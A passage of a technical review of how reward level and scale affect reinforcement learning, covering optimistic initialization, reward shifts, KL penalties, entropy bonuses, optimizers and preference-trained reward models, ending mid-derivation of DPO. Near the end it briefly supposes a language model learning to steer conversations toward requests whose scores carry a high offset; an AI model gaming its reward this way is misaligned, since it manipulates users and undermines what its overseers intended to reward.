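*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this kind of equivalence unrealistically strict, because both learners must see the same sequence of samples. The condition is less strict than this suggests for learners that store their values in a table. Wiewiora also proved that after the same experience, the two learners choose each action with the same probability, provided their choices depend only on differences between estimates. Any given history is therefore equally likely for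 both.

Suppose a greedy learner can go left for a reward of 1 or right for a reward of 2, and always returns to the same state. Let $\gamma$ and the step size both be 0.5, and suppose the learner happens to go left first. The table shows each choice and the resulting estimates for left and right.

| Step | Rewards 1 and 2, start at 0 | Rewards −2 and −1, start at 0 | Rewards 1 and 2, start at 6 |
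|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left: 0.5, 0 | Left: −1, 0 | Left: 5, 6 |
| 2 | Left: 0.88, 0 | Right: −1, −0.5 | Right: 5, 5.5 |
| 3 | Left: 1.16, 0 | Right: −1, −0.88 | Right: 5, 5.13 |
| 4 | Left: 1.37, 0 | Right: −1, −1.16 | Right: 5, 4.84 |
| 5 | Left: 1.53, 0 | Left: −1.75, −1.16 | Left: 4.25, 4.84 |

When the rewards are positive and the estimates start at zero, the learner goes left forever. Its estimate for left approaches 2, and it never learns that always going right is worth 4. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them negative, and the learner now tries both actions. It goes left for the last time on step 11 and then always goes right. In the last column, the rewards are the original ones, but the estimates start at 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. The choices are the same as in the middle column, and every estimate is 6 higher.

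### The starting expectation as the zero point

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple condition for the first update. If all the estimates start at $Q_{\text{init}}$, trying an action raises its estimate when

$$r > (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}$$

and lowers it when the reward is below this threshold. The right side is the reward per step that would justify the starting estimate.

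If a learner's estimates start at 0, the threshold is 0, so the sign of the reward decides whether the learner stays or moves on. If they start at 6 and $\gamma = 0.5$, the threshold is 3, and rewards of 1 and 2 both fall short although they are positive. If they start at −10, the threshold is −5, and a reward of −2 exceeds it. A learner that goes left first then raises its estimate for left from −10 to −8.5 and never tries going right, even though both rewards are negative. The starting estimate therefore sets the threshold for this kind of exploration, and rewards below that threshold push the learner toward other actions, whatever their sign. Negative rewards have a reputation for encouraging exploration because most programs start their estimates near zero.

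In the example, the learner finds the better action fastest when its initial estimates are optimistic about one action and pessimistic about the other. If the estimates start at 3, the threshold is 1.5. Going left lowers the estimate to 2.75 and going right raises it to 3.25, so the learner finds the better action after trying each once. A baseline between the two rewards had the same advantage in policy-gradient learning. But to choose such initial estimates, the designer has to know roughly what the best action is worth.

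When it is unclear how to set the initial values, high ones are usually safer than low ones. Wiewiora cites an earlier result on tasks where the learner must find a goal. If the initial values are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are optimistic and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially.

Too much optimism also slows learning, because the learner has to try everything repeatedly before its estimates come down. Müller and Kudenko show this on a 25-by-25 grid, with shaping rewards that make the total reward 0 for every best action and negative for every other. Learners that started at +1 or −1 had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took much longer to become stable, and a very slightly pessimistic start solved that problem. *ReversedQ* (2026) modifies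 an algorithm whose designers set its starting values to twice the highest possible return so that they could prove a guarantee. Halving these values made a large difference in practice.

### Why optimism fades in neural networks

In *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014) shifted the rewards in Atari games to make a learner's initial values optimistic. The learner estimated each value as a weighted sum of screen features. Starting every weight at the same positive number would have given higher values to screens with more active features. Weights of zero give every screen the same value, so Machado and colleagues kept the weights at zero and lowered the rewards to make that value optimistic.

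Machado and colleagues first divided each reward by the size of the first nonzero reward in the game, so they did not need to know the scale of the scores in advance. They then subtracted $1-\gamma$ from the reward at every step. Over an endless run, the discounted subtractions add up to −1, so an estimate of zero amounts to expecting one reward of the size first seen. Because the games do end, a learner could avoid later subtractions by finishing early. To prevent this, they applied the subtractions for the remaining steps, up to the maximum length, when the game ended.

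In Freeway, the player scores a point for getting a chicken across a busy road, which takes dozens of upward moves. A learner choosing at random among 18 actions rarely succeeds. The optimistic learner improved faster than the ordinary one with both step sizes tested. In Private Eye, the optimistic learner took longer to learn which situations were bad, but with the larger step size it reached rewards that the ordinary learner never found.

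Optimism is harder to maintain in a neural network than in a table, where the estimate for an untried action stays at its initial value. A network's estimates share weights, so training on some actions also changes the estimates for others. Suppose each estimate is the sum of a shared bias weight, which starts at 10, and a separate weight for each action, which starts at 0. The learner trains on nine actions whose values average 3, the best being worth 4. Plain gradient descent fits all nine values exactly and leaves the shared bias at 3.7. If a tenth action becomes available, its estimate is 3.7 instead of the 10 it would have in a table, so a greedy learner chooses the action worth 4 and leaves the new one untried.

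Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) saw this in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, using ten small networks whose outputs all started near 3. Training on a handful of points also changed the outputs elsewhere, by very different amounts in different networks. A reward shift has the same weakness. The algebra above still holds for a network if $-k$ is a fixed number added to its output, but exploration relied on the estimates for untried actions staying at their starting level, and training the network changes them.

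Rashid and colleagues' remedy keeps the optimism outside the network. Their algorithm, OPIQ, counts how often the learner has taken each action in each state, $N(s,a)$, and adds a bonus to the network's estimate:

$$Q^+(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^M}$$

With $M = 2$, an untried action has a bonus of $C$, which falls to $C/4$ after one try and $C/100$ after nine. The learner uses $Q^+$ both to choose actions and to value the next state, so it also favors actions that lead toward something untried. In tasks with images, the same screen rarely appears twice, so the program groups similar states before counting.

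They compared OPIQ with simpler ways of creating optimism. On a chain of 100 states with a small reward near one end and a large one at the other, every learner that subtracted a constant from the rewards settled for the small reward. In a maze with a single reward at the goal, only OPIQ and its variants found the goal. Subtracting a constant had very little effect there, even when combined with a bonus for rarely visited states. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms, far more than the other methods, in 12.5 million steps.

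### Reward shifting as an exploration method

In *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic about shifting rewards. They proposed negative shifts for exploration and positive shifts for learning from fixed data, and tested both on neural networks with ten runs per method.

The exploration tests used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and four navigation tasks on small grids. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward made DQN learn faster. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is like starting every value estimate 50 higher.

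Sun and colleagues also tested random network distillation (RND), which rewards the learner for novelty. RND trains one network to predict the output of a fixed, randomly weighted network and uses the prediction error as a bonus. The error is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar. In their version, the bonus starts at 1 everywhere, which amounts to a positive reward shift and makes the starting value estimates pessimistic. DQN did worse with this bonus than without it.

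Subtracting a constant solved the problem. With a shift of −1, the bonus starts at 0, and the learner did better than ordinary DQN. With a shift of −1.5, the bonus starts at −0.5, and the learner did better than DQN with a shift of −0.5. Both learners in each comparison had the same initial offset, so the results suggest that the novelty signal helps once its unintended pessimism is removed.

Learning from fixed data calls for the opposite approach. The learner cannot try an action to check its estimate, so an action missing from the data can keep a wrongly high value. A positive shift raises the estimates for actions in the data above those for unfamiliar ones, so the learner stays close to what it has seen. Sun and colleagues added positive and negative shifts to two algorithms designed for fixed data, BCQ and CQL. Positive shifts improved results in all their experiments, and negative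 shifts made them worse.

For simulated walking robots, which learn by acting, they trained three value networks on the same experience with reward shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one at random for each policy update. This did better than TD3, the algorithm they started from, on all five robots. On most of them it also did better than a version with three unshifted networks, so the gain did not come only from having more networks.

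Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for choosing the size of the shift. Müller and Kudenko point out that the analysis also ignores the ends of episodes, which can make a constant shift change the best policy. On a navigation task that ends only at the goal, a negative shift also penalizes every step, which still favors the shortest route. For Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls, a positive shift also adds a bonus for every step it stays up. Some of the improvement on Hopper's data may therefore come from this bonus rather than from caution.

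The failures that Rashid and colleagues found are harder to reconcile with these results. Their chain and maze probably required longer sequences of untried actions, so the optimism had to last through more training before it led the agent to the reward. If so, a reward shift is a simple method for moderately difficult tasks, but hard ones need a source of optimism that training on other states cannot reduce.

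### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) gives the clearest numbers on the direction of the shift. Its learner decides how many candidate strings an evolutionary algorithm generates at each step of its search for a string of $n$ ones. The reward is the improvement in the string minus the number of candidates evaluated. With the original rewards, a variant of DQN hardly changed its policy during training, and making up to half of its choices random barely helped. The next table shows the search time divided by $n$, averaged over ten training runs, so lower is better.

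| Shift | $n = 100$ | $n = 300$ |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 6.79 | 8.55 |
| +1 | 6.81 | 8.60 |
| −1 | 5.68 | 7.04 |
| −3 | 5.42 | 6.48 |
| −5 | 5.52 | 6.12 |
| Negative, set automatically | 5.44 | 5.99 |
| Optimal policy | 5.31 | 5.75 |

Every negative shift beat every positive one, at these sizes and at the two others in the study. The automatic version calculates the shift from rewards collected before training, with a multiplier found by trial and error. With a shift of −3, the policy also changed much more from one evaluation to the next, as expected if the learner was exploring. But a search ends when the string is complete, so a negative shift also penalizes every extra step, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this penalty from that of exploration.

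Müller and Kudenko found a case in which raising the rewards worked best. They gave DQN shaping rewards that hinted at a good strategy, and added a constant to the reward on every step except the last, where they corrected for it. On Mountain Car, with its usual reward of −1 per step, only constants of 0 and +1 led to reliable solutions, and +1 was better. The step penalty had made the starting estimates optimistic, and adding 1 canceled it, which let the learner follow the hint instead of trying everything. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the correction for +1 adds a reward of 100 when an episode ends, which may also have helped. On pole balancing, where each step gives +1, only constants of zero or below worked.

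In policy-gradient programs, an offset can disrupt learning without encouraging useful exploration. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) shifted the rewards of PPO agents that defend a simulated computer network. The shift moved the correct values far from the critic's initial predictions, which made the critic's updates very large. The standard program limits the combined size of the critic's and the policy's updates, so it scaled both down and the policy hardly learned. The researchers had to give the two networks separate limits and retune the program before they could study shifts.

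The most recent work on optimism follows Rashid and colleagues in keeping optimism separate from the main network. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a bonus added to the reward cannot attract a learner to an action it has never taken, since the learner receives the bonus only after acting. Their method, VBE, adds the bonus to the estimated value, so it can influence whether the learner tries an action for the first time.

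VBE starts with a fixed network $f$ that has random weights, and trains a second network to predict its output. The learner's bonus for an action is the gap between the two, or the largest gap if there are several such pairs. The second network does not learn from $f$ directly. It learns by temporal differences from an artificial reward,

$$f(s,a) - \gamma f(s',a')$$

for which $f$ is exactly the correct value function. The gap therefore closes about as slowly as the errors in the learner's real values. It also stays large for actions that lead toward poorly explored states.

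Wahab and colleagues tested this on Deep Sea, a grid in which a learner reaches the far corner only by going right at every step. On a grid of size 50, a learner choosing at random would succeed about once in $10^{15}$ episodes. They removed all rewards and counted the states that each method visited in 10,000 episodes. VBE reached all 1,275 states, while RND and another method based on reward bonuses largely stopped finding new ones early on. A variant that trained the second network directly on the output of $f$ reached fewer states, probably because the bonus vanished too soon. On six Atari games, VBE's advantage was much smaller. RND did about as well as VBE on most of them, and no method did well on Private Eye.

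Wahab and colleagues also reversed the position scale in one of their tasks, River Swim, before running the comparison. In this task, a fish has to swim upstream to reach the larger of two rewards. The usual version represents positions farther upstream with larger inputs, and networks with random starting weights often give higher values to larger inputs. Some methods' starting estimates therefore happened to favor swimming upstream, which made those methods look better than they were.

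## Where the size of rewards matters: entropy bonuses, KL penalties and step sizes

Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy, even when the learner can end the episode. But many learners maximize reward together with a second term, such as a penalty for moving away from a reference policy or a bonus for acting randomly. Multiplying the rewards by 10 doesn't change the second term, so that term counts a tenth as much relative to reward as before.

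### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often keep a frozen copy of the original model as a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They measure how far the trained policy has moved from it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The model then maximizes

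$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $y$ is a complete answer and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of which policy is best. Since $r = \beta\ln e^{r/\beta}$, both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

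Let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all answers, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective is then $\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

The ratio between the probabilities of two answers $a$ and $b$ shows what happens to the level and size of reward:

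$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Only the difference between the rewards appears, divided by $\beta$, so their level cancels but their size still matters. The table assumes two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy.

| Rewards | $\beta$ | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
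| 101, 100 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 10, 0 | 0.5 | 0.999999998 |
| 0.1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 10, 0 | 5 | 0.88 |

Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the better answer almost certain, and multiplying $\beta$ by 10 as well undoes the change.

The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy is right 1% of the time, rewards of 1 and 0 with $\beta = 0.5$ raise this to 7%. Reaching 90% requires a $\beta$ of about 0.15, whereas a policy that starts at 50% reaches 90% with a $\beta$ of about 0.46. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating $\beta$ from it.

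As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of wrong answers goes to zero and the correct ones keep their relative probabilities from the reference. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, any mixture of correct answers earns a reward of 1, so nothing determines how the model should divide its probability among them, but even a tiny penalty is enough to determine it.

A real network may be unable to represent the ideal mixture, and then a small $\beta$ can reduce variety. In one of Dymetman's examples, three of five possible answers are correct. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and divides its correct answers much as the reference does. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. If the network can represent only these two, the repetitive policy scores higher than the varied one once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064.

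### Entropy bonuses and temperature

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H(\pi)$ to the expected reward, where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. With $n$ actions, the divergence from a policy that chooses uniformly at random is $\ln n - H(\pi)$. Apart from a constant, the bonus is therefore a KL penalty with the uniform policy as the reference, and the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. With two actions, rewards of 1 and 0, and $\alpha = 0.5$, the better action again gets 0.88. In a task with several steps, the action value replaces the reward:

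$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Here $Q$ also includes the entropy bonuses the learner will receive later. Researchers call $\alpha$ the *temperature* because a high value makes behavior more random.

The soft actor-critic algorithm (SAC) is built on this objective. Its first version had no separate temperature setting, but scaling the rewards up had the same effect as lowering the temperature. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) tests reward scales of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. When rewards were too small, the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to make use of them. When they were too large, the robot learned quickly at first, but the policy soon became almost deterministic and got stuck with poor behavior. The reward scale was the only setting the researchers had to tune for each task. The best value was 5 on four of the six benchmark tasks, 20 on one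 version of Humanoid and 10 on another.

Later that year, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, automated the choice. A fixed temperature is hard to set because the size of the returns differs between tasks and also grows as the policy improves. Their version lets the designer choose a target entropy $\bar H$ instead, and adjusts $\alpha$ to minimize

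$$J(\alpha) = \alpha\,\left(H(\pi) - \bar H\right)$$

$\alpha$ falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. Multiplying the rewards by 10 now makes the temperature ten times as high and leaves the policy the same, once $\alpha$ has adjusted.

Haarnoja and colleagues set the target entropy to −1 for each dimension of the action, so the target for a robot with six motors is −6. The entropy of a continuous choice can be negative. For example, if each motor's command lies between −1 and 1, a uniform choice from an interval 0.37 wide has an entropy of −1. With this rule, SAC worked well on all the benchmark tasks without a separate search for each. The team also trained a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours. Testing five reward scales on it would have taken five such runs.

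The entropy target can also be too high. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) points out that the temperature grows without limit if no policy can reach the target. With two actions, for example, entropy cannot exceed 0.69, so a target of 1 would drive the learner to choose at random forever.

### How an entropy bonus brings back the level of reward

SAC adds an entropy bonus to the reward at every step until the episode ends. A positive bonus therefore rewards the agent for staying in the episode, like the survival bonuses described earlier.

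*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows this on a chain of five positions. The learner starts at the left end, loses 0.05 per step, and ends the episode by reaching the right end. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, so a uniform policy has an entropy of 0.69. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the bonus is 0.14 per step, which turns the loss into a net gain of about 0.09.

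SAC made almost no progress with this fixed temperature. With automatic tuning it eventually learned to finish every time, but slowly, because the temperature first had to fall far enough. Yu and colleagues tried two remedies, and both worked. One subtracts a running average from the bonus so that the bonus averages zero. The other removes the bonus from the value estimates and uses entropy only when updating the policy. Ordinary SAC also solved a version of the chain in which the episode continues after the learner reaches the goal, which confirms that ending the episode there caused the problem.

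The same problem appeared with a simulated two-legged robot that earns up to 300 for walking to a distant point and loses 100 if it falls. After about a million steps of training, the robot began doing the splits. It neither fell nor moved forward, so it could collect entropy bonuses until the time limit. The bonuses soon shrank, but a million steps later the policy had still not recovered. On a harder course with obstacles, removing the bonus from the value estimates worked better than centering it.

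The bonus can also become a penalty. If the designer measures the same action in units ten times as large, its range shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy of a uniform policy drops from 0.69 to −1.61. With $\alpha = 0.2$, this change of units lowers every reward by 0.46. A bonus of 0.14 per step becomes a penalty of 0.32, which gives the learner a reason to end the episode early. SAC's usual entropy target is negative, so the bonus is a penalty on each step once the policy reaches that target.

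A KL penalty does not favor longer or shorter answers in this way, because the reference policy already includes a probability of stopping after each token. If every answer earns the same reward, the best policy is the reference policy, so answer lengths stay as they were under it. With the same rewards but an entropy bonus at every token and no discounting, the best policy would be uniform over all possible answers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000 answers of one token and 10 billion of two, so almost all the probability would go to the longest answers allowed.

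### Step sizes and optimizers

Reward size can affect learning even when the objective has no second term. In plain gradient descent, multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the policy as multiplying the step size by 10, so a step size that was safe may become too large.

Most deep learning programs use other optimizers, such as Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running mean $m$ of the gradient and a running mean $v$ of its square, and changes the parameter by

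$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all gradients are ten times as large, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ both grow tenfold and the factor cancels, unless the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ matters.

The cancellation takes time because $v$ usually changes much more slowly than $m$. Suppose the gradient has been steady and the designer multiplies the rewards by 10 mid-training. With Adam's common settings of 0.9 and 0.999 for the two averages, updates are nearly five times their normal size after ten steps and return to normal over the next few thousand.

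Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *ANS*, point out that Adam removes reward scale from the policy's updates but not from the value network's. A value network learns from the gap between its prediction and a target, and scaling the rewards changes the target but not the prediction. If the network predicts 2 and the target is 3, the error is +1. With rewards half as large, the target is 1.5 and the error is −0.5, so the prediction moves down instead of up. Large targets also take longer to reach. If Adam moves a network's bias weight by about 0.001 per update, it takes about 1,000 updates to raise that weight from 0 to 1 and 100,000 to raise it to 100.

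Wu and colleagues trained simulated robots at different reward scales with two algorithms, DDPG and the actor-critic method A2C. They undid the scaling in the value estimates before using them to train the policy, so any difference in performance had to come from the value network. On some tasks, a learner that learned nothing at one scale performed well at another. A2C did badly on a walking task when rewards were halved, but multiplying rewards by 5 or 10 was usually harmless and sometimes helpful.

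They linked the failures to units that output zero for every input and so stop learning. Smaller rewards produced more of these inactive units, whereas smaller step sizes produced fewer. So for the value network, shrinking the rewards cannot replace lowering the step size. Their results also conflict with the common advice to keep rewards small, though they tested only networks with a few layers.

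Two other common features of training programs make the policy's updates depend on reward scale, even with Adam. One is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit to that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and two batches give gradients of length 0.1 and 0.4. Neither exceeds the limit, so the second batch has four times the influence of the first. If the rewards are ten times as large, the lengths are 1 and 4, clipping cuts both to 0.5, and the batches have equal influence.

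The other is the weight on the value loss when the policy and the value estimate share a network. Suppose the policy loss and the value loss contribute equally to the gradient in the shared layers, and the program normalizes advantages, so reward scale does not affect the policy's part. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the value part at least ten times as large, and the policy's share falls from 50% to 9% or less. Adam receives only the sum of the two parts, so it cannot restore the balance, and a designer would have to lower the weight on the value loss. For the same reason, Adam cannot cancel a change in the size of rewards relative to a KL penalty or an entropy bonus.

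### Entropy coefficients for language models

In language-model training, an entropy bonus is hard to balance against the reward. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, describes two training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same entropy coefficient. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained only on mathematics problems, but rose out of control when it trained on a mixture of mathematics and programming. Mistral's researchers controlled entropy better by raising PPO's upper clipping limit, as DAPO does.

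Gu and colleagues needed entropy bonus coefficients of 0.002 for one model and 0.005 for another to raise entropy visibly without making training unstable. *What Broke & Why* concludes that a single bonus for the whole model has no stable setting, because the pressure toward low entropy changes during training while the bonus stays fixed. This claim is too strong in theory, because every positive coefficient has a unique best policy. But that policy may be useless, and training may pass through a collapse before reaching it.

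The difficulty probably arises because the bonus is always present, while the reward signal disappears whenever all the answers to a question score the same. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the bonus favors unusually surprising tokens even in wrong answers. A dataset with many questions that are too easy or too hard would therefore need a smaller coefficient.

### Recent evidence on the KL coefficient

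Some recent methods drop the KL penalty. Dymetman reports that their developers argue it is needlessly conservative for models that write long chains of reasoning. Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, the objective is reward alone, so the scale of the rewards no longer affects which policy is best.

Several results on mathematics support this choice. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the penalty raised the average scores of two models by 2.4 and 1.9 points. *AGPO* (2026) compares penalty coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on a 7-billion-parameter model. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 0.001 lowered single-attempt accuracy by 0.9 to 1.6 points on all five benchmarks. However, performance without the penalty declined if training continued for hundreds of updates. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), the penalty made little difference to a smaller model.

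In other studies, removing the KL penalty made performance worse. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a translation model gave much shorter and less informative outputs without the penalty. Coefficients of 0.001 and 0.005 worked best, while 0.02 and 0.05 limited the model's improvement. *SpatialThinker* (2025) found that a model trained to reason about images did best with a coefficient of 0.01 and noticeably worse with no penalty, particularly on three-dimensional tasks.

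The studies disagree partly because they measure different things over different lengths of training. In *APO* (2025), another study of models that process images, the model without the penalty led on a reasoning test for most of training, but then its score began to fall. It also did worse on general benchmarks. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found larger gains in mathematics without the penalty, but the penalty preserved factual accuracy and the match between the model's confidence and its success rate. A study that reports only mathematics scores after a short run would miss these drawbacks of removing the penalty.

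The penalty can also keep training from breaking down. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model with a coefficient of 0.0001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. When they trained a 104-billion-parameter model without the penalty, training broke down. The program that generated answers and the one that updated the model assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens, entropy collapsed, and the reward fell. The trillion-parameter model later trained stably without the penalty, after Tang and colleagues retrained the original model on shortened correct answers.

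Even a small coefficient can heavily penalize drift that doesn't improve a model's answers, while leaving the model almost free to become more accurate. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time. If it stopped giving wrong answers and kept its correct ones in the same proportions, its divergence from the reference would be $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. With $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty would be 0.0046, which is tiny compared with a reward of 1. But if unhelpful drift also added 0.05 to the divergence per token, a 10,000-token answer would have a divergence of 500 and a penalty of 0.5.

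The same KL coefficient can have different effects in different programs. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined how programs estimate the divergence from sampled answers. The simplest estimate for each token is $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but adding it directly to the loss gives an average gradient of zero, by the same identity that keeps baselines from biasing the gradient. The supposed penalty then contributes only noise. When they added the estimate to the loss, Llama-3.1-8B became unstable with three of the four coefficients they tried.

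GRPO programs usually add a different KL estimate to the loss, but this worked less well than subtracting the simple estimate from the reward. With $\beta = 0.05$, subtracting the simple estimate from the reward scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions for one model, and 16% and 4% higher for another. Both methods were stable, and both gave better results with lower coefficients between 0.05 and 1. When the model learned from older answers, however, training was unstable without a penalty, and a coefficient of 0.005 stabilized it.

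Developers can also let the program adjust the coefficient, much as SAC adjusts its temperature. *ClaHF* (2026) describes a controller for text classifiers that chooses $\beta$ to keep the divergence close to a target. The designer then decides how far the policy may move instead of setting $\beta$ directly.

A published coefficient means little without the scale of the rewards. A penalty of 0.01 with rewards of 1 and 0 defines the same best policy as a penalty of 0.1 with rewards of 10 and 0. Likewise, the effect of a reward of 10 depends on the penalty. If one answer earns 10 and another earns 0, the difference multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 22,000 when $\beta = 1$, but only by about 1.1 when $\beta = 100$. Where GRPO divides by the standard deviation before adding the penalty to the loss, the original reward scale cancels, and $\beta$ is measured against the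 standardized signal.

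## Rewards learned from human preferences have no fixed zero

When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the designer has chosen both numbers. Nobody can write such a rule for a tactful apology or a clear explanation, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer. Judges find it easier to choose between two answers than to score each one, and most reward models learn from such choices. A choice shows which answer is better, but not whether either is good.

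### Fitting scores to comparisons

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to a prompt $x$, it is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\left(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores predict that the judges will split evenly between two answers. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of them will choose the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%.

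Training minimizes $-\ln\sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$, where $a$ is the answer the judge chose. Let $p$ be the probability the formula gave to this choice. If the program stores the scores in a table, one update with step size $\alpha$ raises the score of $a$ by $\alpha(1-p)$ and lowers the score of $b$ by the same amount. If both scores start at 0 and $\alpha = 0.1$, they become +0.05 and −0.05. If judges choose $a$ three times out of four, the gap between the scores settles at $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

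The two changes cancel, so the average score for a prompt stays where it started. In a neural network, prompts share weights and the averages drift, but the comparisons don't favor any particular level. Adding any amount $f(x)$ to all the scores for prompt $x$ leaves every prediction unchanged. The table shows two sets of scores that fit the same data equally well.

| Answer | First fit | Second fit | Chance of beating the other answer to the same prompt |
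|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better | 3 | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| Prompt 1, worse | 1 | −2.5 | 0.12 |
| Prompt 2, better | −4 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Prompt 2, worse | −5 | 5 | 0.27 |

In the first fit, the worse answer to prompt 1 scores 5 points more than the better answer to prompt 2, but in the second fit it scores 8.5 points less. We can compare scores for different prompts only if we make a further assumption, such as that judges can also say which of two answers to different prompts serves its own prompt better.

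Much of the usual training doesn't need this assumption. A group baseline subtracts $f(x)$ along with everything else the answers to one prompt have in common, and the best policy under a KL penalty depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. The assumption matters when a program applies one threshold to all prompts. Suppose a developer keeps every answer that scores above 0 as training data. With the first fit, that means both answers to prompt 1 and neither answer to prompt 2, and the second fit reverses the selection.

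The offset also matters in conversations where the model receives a score after each turn, because its reply influences what the user writes next and therefore which offset the next score includes. A reply that is worse by 1 point but leads to a kind of request with an offset of +5 would bring a larger total. The model could then learn to steer conversations toward requests that happen to score high.

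### Judges' disagreement sets the size of the gaps

The formula contains a hidden choice of unit. A more general version multiplies the gap by a factor $q$, which measures how consistent the judges are:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\left(q\,[r(x,a) - r(x,b)]\right)$$

A 73% preference fits a gap of 1 with $q = 1$ or a gap of 0.5 with $q = 2$. The data determine only the product of $q$ and the gap, and most programs set $q$ to 1. Careless judging then makes the fitted gaps smaller. Suppose the choices of one group of judges produce a gap of 2 between two answers, and those of a less attentive group produce a gap of 1 between the same two answers. With a KL coefficient of 1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7.4 in the first case and by 2.7 in the second.

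The size of the reward gaps also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes a common way to build choice models, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random amount and the judge picks the option with the larger total. With two options, random amounts from the slightly lopsided Gumbel distribution give the Bradley–Terry formula, while amounts from a normal distribution give the older Thurstone model. With standard noise in both models, a 75% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.10 under Bradley–Terry and 0.95 under Thurstone, and a 99% preference to gaps of 4.60 and 3.29. The 99% gap is 4.2 times the 75% gap under Bradley–Terry but 3.4 times under Thurstone, so no change of unit makes the two models agree.

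If judges always choose the same one of two answers, the best-fitting reward gap between the two answers is infinite, and training keeps widening the gap until the designer stops training. If half the judges strongly prefer a blunt answer and half strongly prefer a gentle one, the fitted gap is zero, the same as if no judge had a preference.

### How direct preference optimization cancels the constant

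In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a total $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

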